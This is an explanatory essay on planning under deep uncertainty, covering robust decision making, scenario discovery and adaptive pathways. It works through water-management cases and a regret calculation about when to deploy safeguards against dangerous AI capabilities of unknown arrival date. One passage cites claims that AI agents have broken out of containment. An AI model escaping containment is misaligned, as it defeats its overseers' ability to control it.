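# Robust decision making and adaptive pathways for AI capabilities whose arrival cannot be dated

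## What is deep uncertainty, and why does it matter for AI planning?

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the possible futures are. Policy analysts use the term for problems such as climate change, long-term water demand and the choice of future energy sources, and they have developed planning methods for these problems that work without an agreed forecast. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts test candidate plans across many simulated futures, find where the plans fail, and revise them. In dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP), planners map sequences of actions and decide in advance which observations will lead them to switch from one action to the next.

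AI companies and the governments that oversee them face this kind of planning problem. Many of the people involved expect AI systems to gain abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, but they disagree by decades about when.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer does not know which drivers will crash next year. Long records show roughly how many will, though, and that is enough to set a premium. This is ordinary risk, and decision theory handles it with a weighted sum. For an action a, the planner lists the possible futures s, works out the outcome o(a, s) that the action would have in each, puts a value v on that outcome, and weights the value by the probability p(s) of that future:

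expected value of a = Σ p(s) × v(o(a, s)), summed over all futures s

The planner then picks the action with the highest total. This calculation needs a model (o), a set of probabilities (p) and a valuation (v). *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research organization RAND, defines deep uncertainty in terms that closely match these three inputs. Deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. Disagreement about any one of these is enough.

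An analyst can always fill the gap with one expert's numbers and calculate an answer, but only people who already trusted that expert have a reason to accept it. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that predictions offered under such conditions often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. The problem is worse when the list of possible futures omits the one that occurs.

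### Two ways to plan

A driver with new tires could estimate that they will last four years and book a replacement for the end of the fourth. Analysts call this predict-then-act, because she makes a forecast and then chooses the plan that suits it. If she changes jobs and doubles her commute, the tires will be bald long before the appointment. Alternatively, she could check the tread every month and order new tires when it is down to 3 millimeters. That is well above the legal minimum of 1.6 millimeters in many countries, and it leaves time for the garage to get the tires in. This is called monitor-and-adapt, and she can do it without knowing the replacement date, as long as she has a gauge and decides in advance which reading will prompt her to order.

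AI capabilities are harder to monitor than tire wear. Tread wears slowly and anyone can measure it, but an AI system may gain an ability abruptly, and the first people able to notice usually work for the company that built it.

The names come from the Dutch and American water and policy analysts who developed the methods. In *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, a farewell lecture at Delft University of Technology, Walker (2011) described the field's half century as a move from "predict and act" to "monitor and adapt". The lecture opens with a line from the economist John Maynard Keynes on matters for which "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability".

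Governments still mostly use the older approach for AI, ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for those at the top, according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. The UK's experience with pandemics shows that this approach can fail even when the ranking is good. An influenza pandemic headed the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations made no allowance for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could pass on. Mengesha and colleagues judge the response to have been ineffective. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those below a 1-in-100,000-year likelihood, which makes it poorly suited to dangers that nobody can date or put a probability on.

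The alternative took about twenty years to develop. In the early 1990s Steven Bankes, at RAND, proposed exploratory modeling, which means running a model many times under different assumptions to see what could happen rather than to predict what will. James Dewar and colleagues, also at RAND, created assumption-based planning for the US Army, in which planners write down a plan's assumptions and watch for signs that one is failing. In 2001 Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave set out adaptive policymaking, in which a policy includes monitoring and prepared corrections from the start. Lempert, Popper and Bankes gave the founding account of RDM in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They asked which actions today would serve long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, rather than what the long-term future would bring. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Walker and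 Judith ter Maat published DAPP in 2013, while working on the management of Dutch rivers.

### What AI planners watch for

In AI, the counterpart of the worn tread is a dangerous capability, which is an ability of an AI system that could enable severe harm, such as substantial help with biological weapons or autonomous hacking. Developers look for dangerous capabilities with capability evaluations, in which a model attempts tasks that would reveal them. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capability from causing harm, such as a classifier that detects and blocks misuse, a check on who the users are, or security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it).

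A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards ("frontier" refers to the most capable current models). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have one. These frameworks contain if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take a specified measure if an evaluation shows a specified capability. Mengesha and colleagues describe evaluations used this way as tripwires rather than forecasts, so the frameworks, at least as written, fit the monitor-and-adapt approach.

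The models under test are already very strong. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Kahn, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, 2026). In October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Computer scientists had long relied on that hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any program can solve certain hard problems. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

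### Forecasts of arrival

Most published forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of these forecasts, found that surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions do. An influential model that compares computing power with the brain's gave a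 median of around 2050 when it appeared in 2020, and versions with updated trend data give about 2030.

Some forecasts have moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when people surveyed in 2016 answered a similar survey in 2019, the group's date for even odds of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076.

Definitions make a bigger difference than any of these revisions. In the 2023 survey, the median year for full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years after the median for outperforming humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to economic deployment, which takes longer than invention. Deployment cannot explain the whole gap, because the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, and a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Much of the gap seems to come from the wording. Even with a single definition,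 framing the question differently shifts the answers by ten to fifteen years.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that a shared definition would settle the matter. People with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The review traces their disagreement to whether larger versions of current systems will suffice for AGI, how quickly new abilities will spread through the economy, and how fast progress will be once AI does much of the research. These are disputes about how the system works (the o in the formula), not only about probabilities. People can also disagree about how to value outcomes. A government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently.

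People disagree most sharply about the speed of research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively, and 20 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about the timing and what governments should do, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study on whether six years of progress could be compressed into two over the next few years. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20 percent, while superforecasters, generalists with strong records on other questions, gave it 8 percent.

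Forecasts from later in 2026 are even further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May. It uses an unusually exact definition of AGI, which is a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying the 80 percent chance of agreement by the 50 percent chance of arrival by the median year gives only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

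Six months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also expected that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers working without AI. Their standard of skill is stricter than the panel's because the AI must surpass top experts, though it need not be cheap or for sale.

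Recent evidence favors the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium problem in about 2054, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution less than two years later. Todd had forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent in September. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had similar trouble with a much shorter horizon. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, 80 percent of the time, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

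This is still a poor basis for picking a date. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and output so far, so the errors were not all in the same direction. The forecasters with the shortest timelines were also surprised. Less than three months before their November update, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model assigned less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration they then inferred from METR's estimate.

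For many purposes, the arrival of AGI is also the wrong date to plan around. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems well short of AGI could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology, and that a capability can matter as soon as it exists inside a company, before anyone deploys it widely.

### Deciding without a date

Suppose that securing a developer's computers against state-backed thieves takes three years, and that the work must be finished by the time AI can do the work of top professionals. A planner who goes by the panel's median would start in 2047. One who expects such AI in 2027 should have started in 2024. Starting midway between these dates, around 2035, would be too early for the first planner and too late for the second.

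RDM and DAPP suggest deciding in advance which observations will prompt which actions, without predicting when those observations will occur. For example, a developer might commit to withholding a model from the public if evaluations show that it gives novices substantial help toward a biological weapon, until a specified safeguard is working. People can agree to this commitment whether they expect that result next year or in 2045. Sarma and colleagues recommend a weaker approach, in which explicit triggers require planners to reassess their assumptions but don't specify what they must do next. For instance, planners should revise any assumptions that depend on slow progress if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI does more than half of AI research.

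The argument for choosing the action beforehand is partly about human behavior. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that skeptical computer scientists used to say there would be plenty of warning before an AI takeover, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites together, or AI solving the great problems of mathematics, and that we could panic then. Aaronson writes that these prophecies have now come true, and complains that many people responded by naming a new sign to wait for. They had named the earlier signs years ahead but had never said what they would do when those signs appeared.

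Mengesha and colleagues warn that parties who plan by observation can still disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a system has crossed it, and that these disputes can block action just as arguments over dates do. The method also depends on having time to respond. Sarma and colleagues think that on the shortest timelines there may be too little time to gather evidence and then adjust, in which case some preparations have to begin before any trigger is met.

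## How does robust decision making work?

Robust decision making starts with an existing plan and tests it against a list of possible futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this running the analysis "backward", because planners usually start with a forecast. An optimist and a pessimist can each add the future they expect to the list, and both can see how the plan performs in those futures.

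In robust decision making, the people responsible first frame the decision. Analysts then test the plans against hundreds or thousands of possible futures and search the results for the conditions in which each plan fails. Everyone weighs the trade-offs and revises the plans, and the cycle of testing and revision repeats with the new plans. RAND began using this process with a Californian water agency in 2007.

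### Framing the decision

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells water wholesale and treats wastewater in a part of Southern California where towns were quickly replacing farms. In 2005, slightly more than half of its supply came from local groundwater, a third from imports and about 1 percent from recycled wastewater. The agency planned to increase groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use more than sixfold by 2025, but it had not considered climate change.

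RDM analysts usually organize the first discussions under four letters, XLRM. X stands for the uncertainties outside the planners' control, L for policy levers, or the actions planners can take, R for the relationships between actions and results, and M for the measures of success. According to RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008), the uncertainties in this case included future weather, how much rain would soak into the aquifer, how far climate change would reduce imports, and whether the recycling program would stay on schedule. The levers included storing surplus water for dry years, recycling sooner, capturing storm water and helping customers use less. For the relationships, the team adapted WEAP, a program from the Stockholm Environment Institute that tracks water flows into and out of a region.

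The team judged each plan by the cost of supplying water through 2040 plus the cost of any shortages, which it priced at about 2.5 times the current cost of imports. A plan failed in a given future if the total exceeded $3.75 billion. That threshold was 20 percent above what the agency would pay if all its planning assumptions held, so the expected cost must have been a little over $3.1 billion.

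### Running the plan through many futures

The analysts who developed RDM had learned to be wary of using models for prediction. When a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands in 1982, skeptics at RAND challenged the combat modelers there to predict the coming war. The modelers had two months and knew which forces each side had, but they declined, saying their models were meant to provide insight. The skeptics wondered how useful that insight could be if nobody trusted the models' predictions. Exploratory modeling is one answer, because a model that cannot predict the future may still show which assumptions would make a plan fail.

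Trying every combination of assumptions is rarely practical. Six uncertain factors with ten possible values each give a million combinations, and a detailed model may take minutes to run each one. Analysts therefore test a sample. In Latin hypercube sampling, a common technique, they divide the range of each factor into equal slices and use one value from each slice. A few hundred runs can cover the full range of every factor, although they will still miss many combinations.

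For the Inland Empire, climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research combined projections from 21 climate models. They found that average summer temperatures would almost certainly rise by 2030, by 0.1 to 2 degrees Celsius. Winter precipitation might increase by about 10 percent but was more likely to fall, by as much as 20 percent. They used these ranges to generate hundreds of monthly weather sequences, which RAND fed into the water model along with different assumptions about everything else.

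The 2005 plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter. RAND then concentrated on 200 cases in which precipitation declined, and the plan exceeded the cost limit in nearly 120 of them. The plan's chance of failing was not necessarily 60 percent, because the sample left out the wetter futures and nobody had weighted the others by how likely they were.

The results will omit any failure that the model cannot produce, however many runs the analysts make. Building a good model can also cost more than a small organization can afford. The Inland Empire team could check its model against temperature and rainfall records going back to 1980, but planners concerned with AI have no comparable record for dangerous capabilities.

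### Finding what the failures have in common

Scenario discovery reduces a list of 120 failures to a short description that is easier to use in a meeting, such as "the plan fails when rainfall drops sharply and imports become scarce". Analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

The analyst first labels every run as a success or a failure. Each run is a point in a space with one axis for each uncertain factor, such as rainfall or the price of imports. PRIM starts with a box around all the points and considers cutting a thin slice off each side, such as the wettest tenth of the runs, the driest tenth, or the tenth with the cheapest imports. TMIP-EMAT, exploratory modeling software for transport planners, calculates how much each possible cut would increase the concentration of relevant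 cases in the box. The algorithm makes the best cut and starts again with the smaller box. It is called "patient" because each cut removes little of the data, so an unlucky early cut does limited damage.

Two numbers describe how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

A box around all the data has perfect coverage, but its density is just the overall failure rate. Cutting the box down raises its density but usually loses some failures. The algorithm keeps every box it produces, and the analyst plots density against coverage and picks a compromise. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) adds interpretability as a third aim, measured by how many factors the box restricts. People can remember a scenario with two or three conditions more easily than one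 with eight.

Uncertain Futures, an online guide to these methods, describes two further stages. In pasting, the algorithm expands the chosen box wherever a cut proves unnecessary. In covering, it removes the runs inside that box and searches the rest for a second group of failures, which may have a different cause.

*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for EMA Workbench, the most widely used Python software for this work, applies PRIM to data from a 2010 paper by Benjamin Bryant and Lempert. Of the 882 runs, 89 (about 10 percent) were of interest. The algorithm cut away a tenth of the remaining data at a time until it reached a box containing 45 runs, all of them of interest. The box's density was therefore 100 percent, but its coverage was only 51 percent because the other 44 runs of interest lay outside it. The box also restricted six factors. Someone preparing for a public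 meeting would probably choose an earlier, larger box that included a few runs that were not of interest.

PRIM has trouble when two factors can make up for each other. Its boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so they fit badly if, for example, a plan can still succeed with lower rainfall as long as imports are cheaper. Some versions rotate the axes to fit better, but then a scenario may depend on a weighted mixture of rainfall and prices, which is harder to explain.

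In the Inland Empire, high costs were likely only if three things happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10 percent, the amount soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imports more than expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan should do reasonably well. *Uncertain Futures* (Groves et al., 2008), a summary of the study, also describes a wet future with successful recycling, in which the agency would have more water than it needed and would have spent too much on new supplies.

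### Weighing the trade-offs and revising the plan

RAND next compared the original plan with eight alternatives. In four static plans, the agency would take some extra measures immediately and then change nothing until 2040. In four adaptive plans, it would also monitor its reserve, the gap between available supply and demand. If the reserve's five-year average fell below a set level, the agency would capture more storm water and do more to improve efficiency.

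Allowing these updates to the original plan cut the number of failures from nearly 120 to about 30. Adding faster recycling and more dry-year storage at the start reduced the number to 25, and the agency chose this version. A static plan that took every measure at the start eliminated almost all the failures.

The case is therefore weak evidence that waiting and watching is better than acting early. The agency expected most local sources to be cheaper than imported water, so acting early would also have saved money. The arguments against it were the staff time it would need and the political goodwill it might use up, and the model included neither. The more impressive result is that a rule for updating the plan removed about three-quarters of the failures without any additional measures at the start. Even that figure is somewhat optimistic, because the simulated agency took the extra measures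 every time its reserve fell below the threshold, while a real one might dispute the reading or run short of money.

Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped the agency build support for the new plan, including among ratepayers who doubted climate change. They were evaluating their own work, but the agency did turn to RAND again. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *2015 IRP* (2015), a later water resources plan, includes a RAND memo on climate resilience as an appendix.

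Analysts can also use the results to identify what someone would have to believe to prefer one option over another. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and Congress brought them back with a federal guarantee against very large losses. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, legislators wanted to know whether it would cost taxpayers money. RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The two factors that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of 2001, and how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured owners.

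The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, which made the guarantee look expensive. At almost any other level of compensation, the guarantee saved money. The simulations could not predict what a future Congress would do, but few people believed it would do nothing after a huge attack, and Congress renewed the program.

Analysts can also search for futures that would prove their own advice wrong. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) demonstrates RDM with early work by David Robalino and Lempert on carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. They assembled 1,611 futures that all matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in their midcentury emissions. A tax combined with a subsidy did better than a tax alone, except where new technology spread easily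 or climate damage was slight. Robalino and Lempert then had an algorithm search for plausible futures that contradicted this conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing their paper and found none.

### Regret and satisficing

The Inland Empire team judged each plan by how often it stayed within a fixed limit. This rule is a form of satisficing, which means looking for a plan that is good enough in as many futures as possible. With the notation used earlier for expected value, and with m as the minimum standard, the planner chooses the action a that has the largest

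number of futures s in which v(o(a, s)) ≥ m

Satisficing is easy to explain, and it suits cases with a natural limit, such as a legal standard or a budget. But it doesn't measure how badly a plan fails. One of the Inland Empire futures cost $5.3 billion, and it counted the same as a future that exceeded the limit by a few dollars.

Regret measures how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future:

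regret(a, s) = max over all plans b of v(o(b, s)) − v(o(a, s))

If the outcomes are costs, a plan's regret is its own cost minus the cost of the cheapest plan in that future. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

minimax regret: choose the a with the smallest value of max over all s of regret(a, s)

Minimizing regret differs from preparing for the worst case. A plan may do badly in a terrible future and still have zero regret there, because every other plan would have done at least as badly. RDM analysts often look for the plan that keeps its regret below some limit in the most futures. Different rules can rank the same plans differently, so the choice of rule belongs in the first step, along with the other decisions about what counts as success.

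### Three plans for a capability without a date

Suppose a planner expects a dangerous capability to arrive sometime in the next eight years. A safeguard costs 10 a year to run. Once the capability exists, each year without the safeguard causes harm valued at 40. Plan A runs the safeguard from the start. Plan B relies on a forecast that the capability will arrive in year 3 and runs the safeguard from then on. Plan C spends 1 a year on monitoring for all eight years and starts running the safeguard half a year after the capability arrives.

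If the capability arrives in year 1, Plan B leaves it unguarded for two years, which costs 80, and then runs safeguards for five years, which costs 50. Plan C costs 8 for monitoring, 20 for the half year without safeguards and 65 for the six and a half years with them. The table gives each plan's cost for three arrival dates, with its regret in parentheses.

| Arrival | Plan A: guard from the start | Plan B: trust the forecast | Plan C: monitor and respond |
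|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 (0) | 130 (50) | 93 (13) |
| Year 3 | 80 (30) | 50 (0) | 73 (23) |
| Year 6 | 80 (37) | 50 (7) | 43 (0) |
| Maximum regret | 37 | 50 | 23 |

Plan C is the best choice under minimax regret, although it has the lowest loss in only one of the three futures. Under satisficing, the choice depends on the largest loss the planner can tolerate. If that limit is 80, only Plan A is acceptable in every future. If it is 100, both A and C are. If it is 50, B is acceptable in two futures, C in one and A in none.

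The same table also shows which probabilities would favor each plan. If the three dates are equally likely, C has the lowest expected cost, at about 70, compared with 77 for B and 80 for A. But a planner who is certain that the capability will arrive in either year 1 or year 3 should never choose C. For that planner, A has the lower expected cost if the chance of arrival in year 1 is above 37.5 percent, and B does if it is below. C's advantage comes from the possibility of a late arrival, when it avoids paying for years of safeguards before they are needed. When A and B have about the same expected cost, a 2 percent chance of arrival in year 6 is enough to make C the best choice.

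### How much delay the monitoring plan can afford

The result depends heavily on the half-year lag. If the capability arrives in year t and the safeguard is running L years later, then

cost of Plan C = 8 + 40L + 10(8 − t − L) = 88 − 10t + 30L

Each year of lag adds 30 to C's cost, because the planner suffers 40 in harm and saves 10 on the safeguard. With a lag of 1.5 years, C costs 123, 103 and 73 for the three dates. Its maximum regret rises to 53, the highest of the three plans. B's maximum regret is still 50, and A's falls to 30 because C is no longer the cheapest plan when the capability arrives in year 6.

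For short lags, the maximum regret is 8 + 30L for C and 52 − 30L for A. These are equal when L is about 0.73 years, so C has the lower maximum regret only if the safeguard is running within about nine months of the capability's arrival. Those nine months have to cover both noticing the capability and putting the safeguard in place. If evaluations miss the capability for six months, the engineers have less than three months left.

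This limit also depends on which plans are on the list. A planner who knew the arrival date would start the safeguard that day and pay 70, 50 or 20. Compared with this ideal, C with a 1.5-year lag has a regret of 53 in every future, while A and B each have a maximum regret of 60. C is then the best plan again, and it remains better than A for lags up to 1.73 years. Savage's rule compares only the plans under consideration, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice between two plans should depend on a third in this way. Anyone who reports a regret should also say what they compared the plan with.

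A planner is unlikely to know the lag either. Suppose that analysts run Plan C with arrival dates spread evenly between year 1 and year 6 and lags spread evenly between zero and two years, and count a run as a failure if Plan C costs more than Plan A's 80. Plan C fails in 55 percent of these runs. Every run in the box "arrival before year 3.5 and a lag of more than 0.9 years" is a failure, so the box's density is 100 percent, but it contains only half of all the failures. A larger box, "arrival before year 5 and a lag of more than 0.6 years", has 84 percent coverage and 83 percent density. No box can match the failures exactly, because the boundary is diagonal, with later arrival allowing a longer lag before Plan C fails.

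The planner cannot choose the arrival date but may be able to shorten the lag. Suppose the lag would be 1.5 years if engineers began work only when the capability appeared, and half a year if they had already built and tested the safeguard and kept it on standby. Call this revised version Plan D. Under minimax regret, D beats A as long as the standby arrangements cost less than 7 over the eight years, slightly less than the planner spends on monitoring. The half-year estimate is a new assumption, so the analysts should vary it too in the next round of runs.

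## How do adaptive pathways link observation to action?

Plan C's engineers start work only after the dangerous capability has arrived. Planners can also start earlier, at an observable point before the existing safeguard stops being good enough. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP) is a method for finding that point. It combines older methods and takes most of its vocabulary from them.

### Watching a plan's assumptions

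RAND developed assumption-based planning for Army 21, the US Army's attempt to plan its doctrine 30 years ahead. The Army had begun by projecting trends, which lose their value when the world changes abruptly, as it did when the Soviet bloc collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) advised planners to list the assumptions behind an existing plan. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. Planners then work out which important assumptions could fail, choose signposts that would reveal a failure, and prepare two kinds of action. Shaping actions are meant to control whether an assumption holds, and hedging actions prepare the organization in case it fails.

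Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates these terms with a dinner date on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, a free table and a working car. The morning's weather forecast is a signpost. Reserving the table and taking an unreliable car to the garage are shaping actions. Asking a neighbor in advance whether you could borrow their car for the date is a hedging action.

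The most troublesome assumptions are often those nobody has written down. In 2000 Dewar's team noticed that a manufacturer's plans took a continuing economic boom for granted. The head of planning agreed that it would be prudent to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done so, and it had no action ready even though it knew about the weak assumption.

Adaptive policymaking, which grew out of this work, puts more emphasis on the prepared actions. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how planners write a basic plan and immediately protect it against the problems they can foresee, mitigating harms they consider likely and hedging against those they are unsure about. They also prepare contingency actions, each with its own trigger, to defend the plan without changing it or to correct it. If the reasoning behind the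 plan is clearly no longer valid, the planners start again.

Adaptive policymaking did not specify the order in which planners should take actions, or how they should choose between hedging against a danger now and waiting for a trigger.

### How much change, and only then when

Dutch water planners had reason to want plans that did not depend on a forecast, because new national climate scenarios in 2006 had forced officials to revise every strategic plan that relied on the old ones. Most studies began with a climate scenario and traced its effects. In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) instead asked how much the climate could change before current water management no longer met its objectives, a threshold they called an adaptation tipping point. They then used the scenarios to estimate how soon that much change might come.

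Suppose a sea wall is adequate for up to 50 centimeters of sea-level rise. It will last 50 years if the sea rises by 10 millimeters a year and 25 years if it rises by 20. New climate projections change the estimated date when the wall will become inadequate but not the 50-centimeter limit, so engineers who disagree about the climate can still agree on the limit.

By looking for tipping points, planners can also learn which problem is likely to come first. Kwadijk and colleagues found that climate change was more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west of the Netherlands than to cause flooding there.

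A tipping point depends on the objective as well as the engineering, since the same wall stops being adequate sooner if the public demands a higher standard of safety. Policymakers sometimes prefer to keep their targets vague, but an action's tipping point can't be defined precisely without a definite target.

### Drawing the map

Haasnoot and colleagues demonstrated DAPP on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. Planners first define success, which in this case meant no floods and enough fresh water for the next 100 years, with shortages no more than once in ten years and no harm to nature. They then compare the present system with a range of futures. In these, the sea rose by 35 to 85 centimeters by 2100, summer rainfall grew slightly or fell by 19 percent, and the population fell from 16 million to 12 million or grew to 24 million.

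Next they list possible actions and estimate when each would reach its tipping point. Haasnoot and colleagues call this time the action's sell-by date. The table shows some of the options for fresh water.

| Action | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make lake levels more flexible | 2030–2040 | Minor |
| Send more Rhine water toward the lake in droughts | 2040 | Minor |
| Raise the lake slightly, with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | Minor |
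| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the lake much further and adapt the infrastructure | After 2100 | Medium |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Medium |

The dates are rough estimates from expert judgment and earlier model runs, and they assume that the climate and the economy change at a steady pace. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the existing policy would last about 30 more years. Newer model runs then showed that their estimates fitted a standard of one shortage in 100 years, much stricter than the one in ten years they had set. The policy would last about 50 more years under the ten-year standard.

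The planners then draw the actions as lines on a diagram that looks like a metro map, with time running from left to right. Each line ends in a terminal where its action reaches its tipping point. Transfer stations show where planners can change to another line, but they cannot travel back. The map usually has a separate time axis for each scenario, because the same tipping point comes sooner in some futures than in others.

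Every route on the map meets the objectives, so people choose among them based on costs, side effects and values. Haasnoot and colleagues drew preferred routes for three outlooks, one favoring government control, one environmental protection, and one markets and new technology. The routes differed, but people with any of the three outlooks could accept more efficient water use as a first step.

The finished plan lists the actions to take now, including those taken only to keep later options available, along with the signposts to monitor and the trigger for each later action. For the IJsselmeer, the first actions were to make lake levels more flexible and use water more efficiently, while the government monitored sea level, the climate and water demand. The case was an illustration with many simplifications, but the Dutch government's Delta Programme later developed its own pathways.

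### Setting the trigger

A planner who waits for the tipping point before starting on the next action will usually be too late. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, reason backward from the tipping point by the lead time, the years needed to study, prepare and build the replacement. This gives the latest moment for a decision. If change is steady, the trigger follows by subtraction:

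trigger = tipping point − rate of change × (lead time + monitoring interval)

The monitoring interval is the time between readings. It belongs in the rule because sea level could pass the trigger the day after one reading, and nobody would know until the next.

Suppose the wall that is adequate for 50 centimeters of sea level rise takes 20 years to replace, and a gauge measures sea level continuously, so the monitoring interval is close to zero.

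| Sea-level rise per year | Rise during lead time | Trigger | Trigger reached | Wall inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 10 cm | 40 cm | Year 80 | Year 100 |
| 10 mm | 20 cm | 30 cm | Year 30 | Year 50 |
| 20 mm | 40 cm | 10 cm | Year 5 | Year 25 |
| 25 mm | 50 cm | 0 cm | Now | Year 20 |

The rule contains no date, so the planners don't have to agree on one, but they do have to agree on a rate. Doubling the rate from 10 to 20 millimeters a year shortens the time before work must start from 30 years to five. If officials read the gauge only every five years, the trigger at the faster rate falls to zero and they should start at once.

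If planners misjudge the rate of sea level rise, the new wall may be ready too late or too early. If they set the trigger at 30 centimeters and the sea rises by 20 millimeters a year, it reaches the trigger in year 15 and the existing wall becomes inadequate in year 25. The replacement isn't ready until year 35, ten years too late. If they set the trigger at 10 centimeters and the sea rises by only 10 millimeters a year, the new wall is ready 20 years before it is needed.

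The right trigger depends on how fast the sea rises during the lead time, after the trigger has been reached. Planners therefore still need a forecast, but it covers the next 20 years rather than the next century. A shorter lead time makes that forecast less important. If builders could replace the wall in ten years, the triggers for rises of 10 and 20 millimeters a year would be 40 and 30 centimeters, half as far apart as before. The subtraction also assumes a constant rate of change, which would be a poor assumption for AI capabilities if they grow exponentially.

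### Choosing what to measure

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts that measure performance, such as flood damage, from those that measure the environment, such as global sea level. Officials find performance signposts more convincing because they measure what the plan is meant to achieve. But many things affect flood damage, including where people build, so a trend may take a long time to become clear. Environmental signposts are closer to the source of the change and often give a clearer, earlier warning.

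The 2018 paper recommends checking that a signpost is measurable, timely, reliable and convincing, and that it is connected to the institutions that would have to act on it. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) has a similar list, but adds that the full set of signposts should be complete but not too large. In work on Army planning, Dewar and colleagues also warned against signposts that an opponent could fake.

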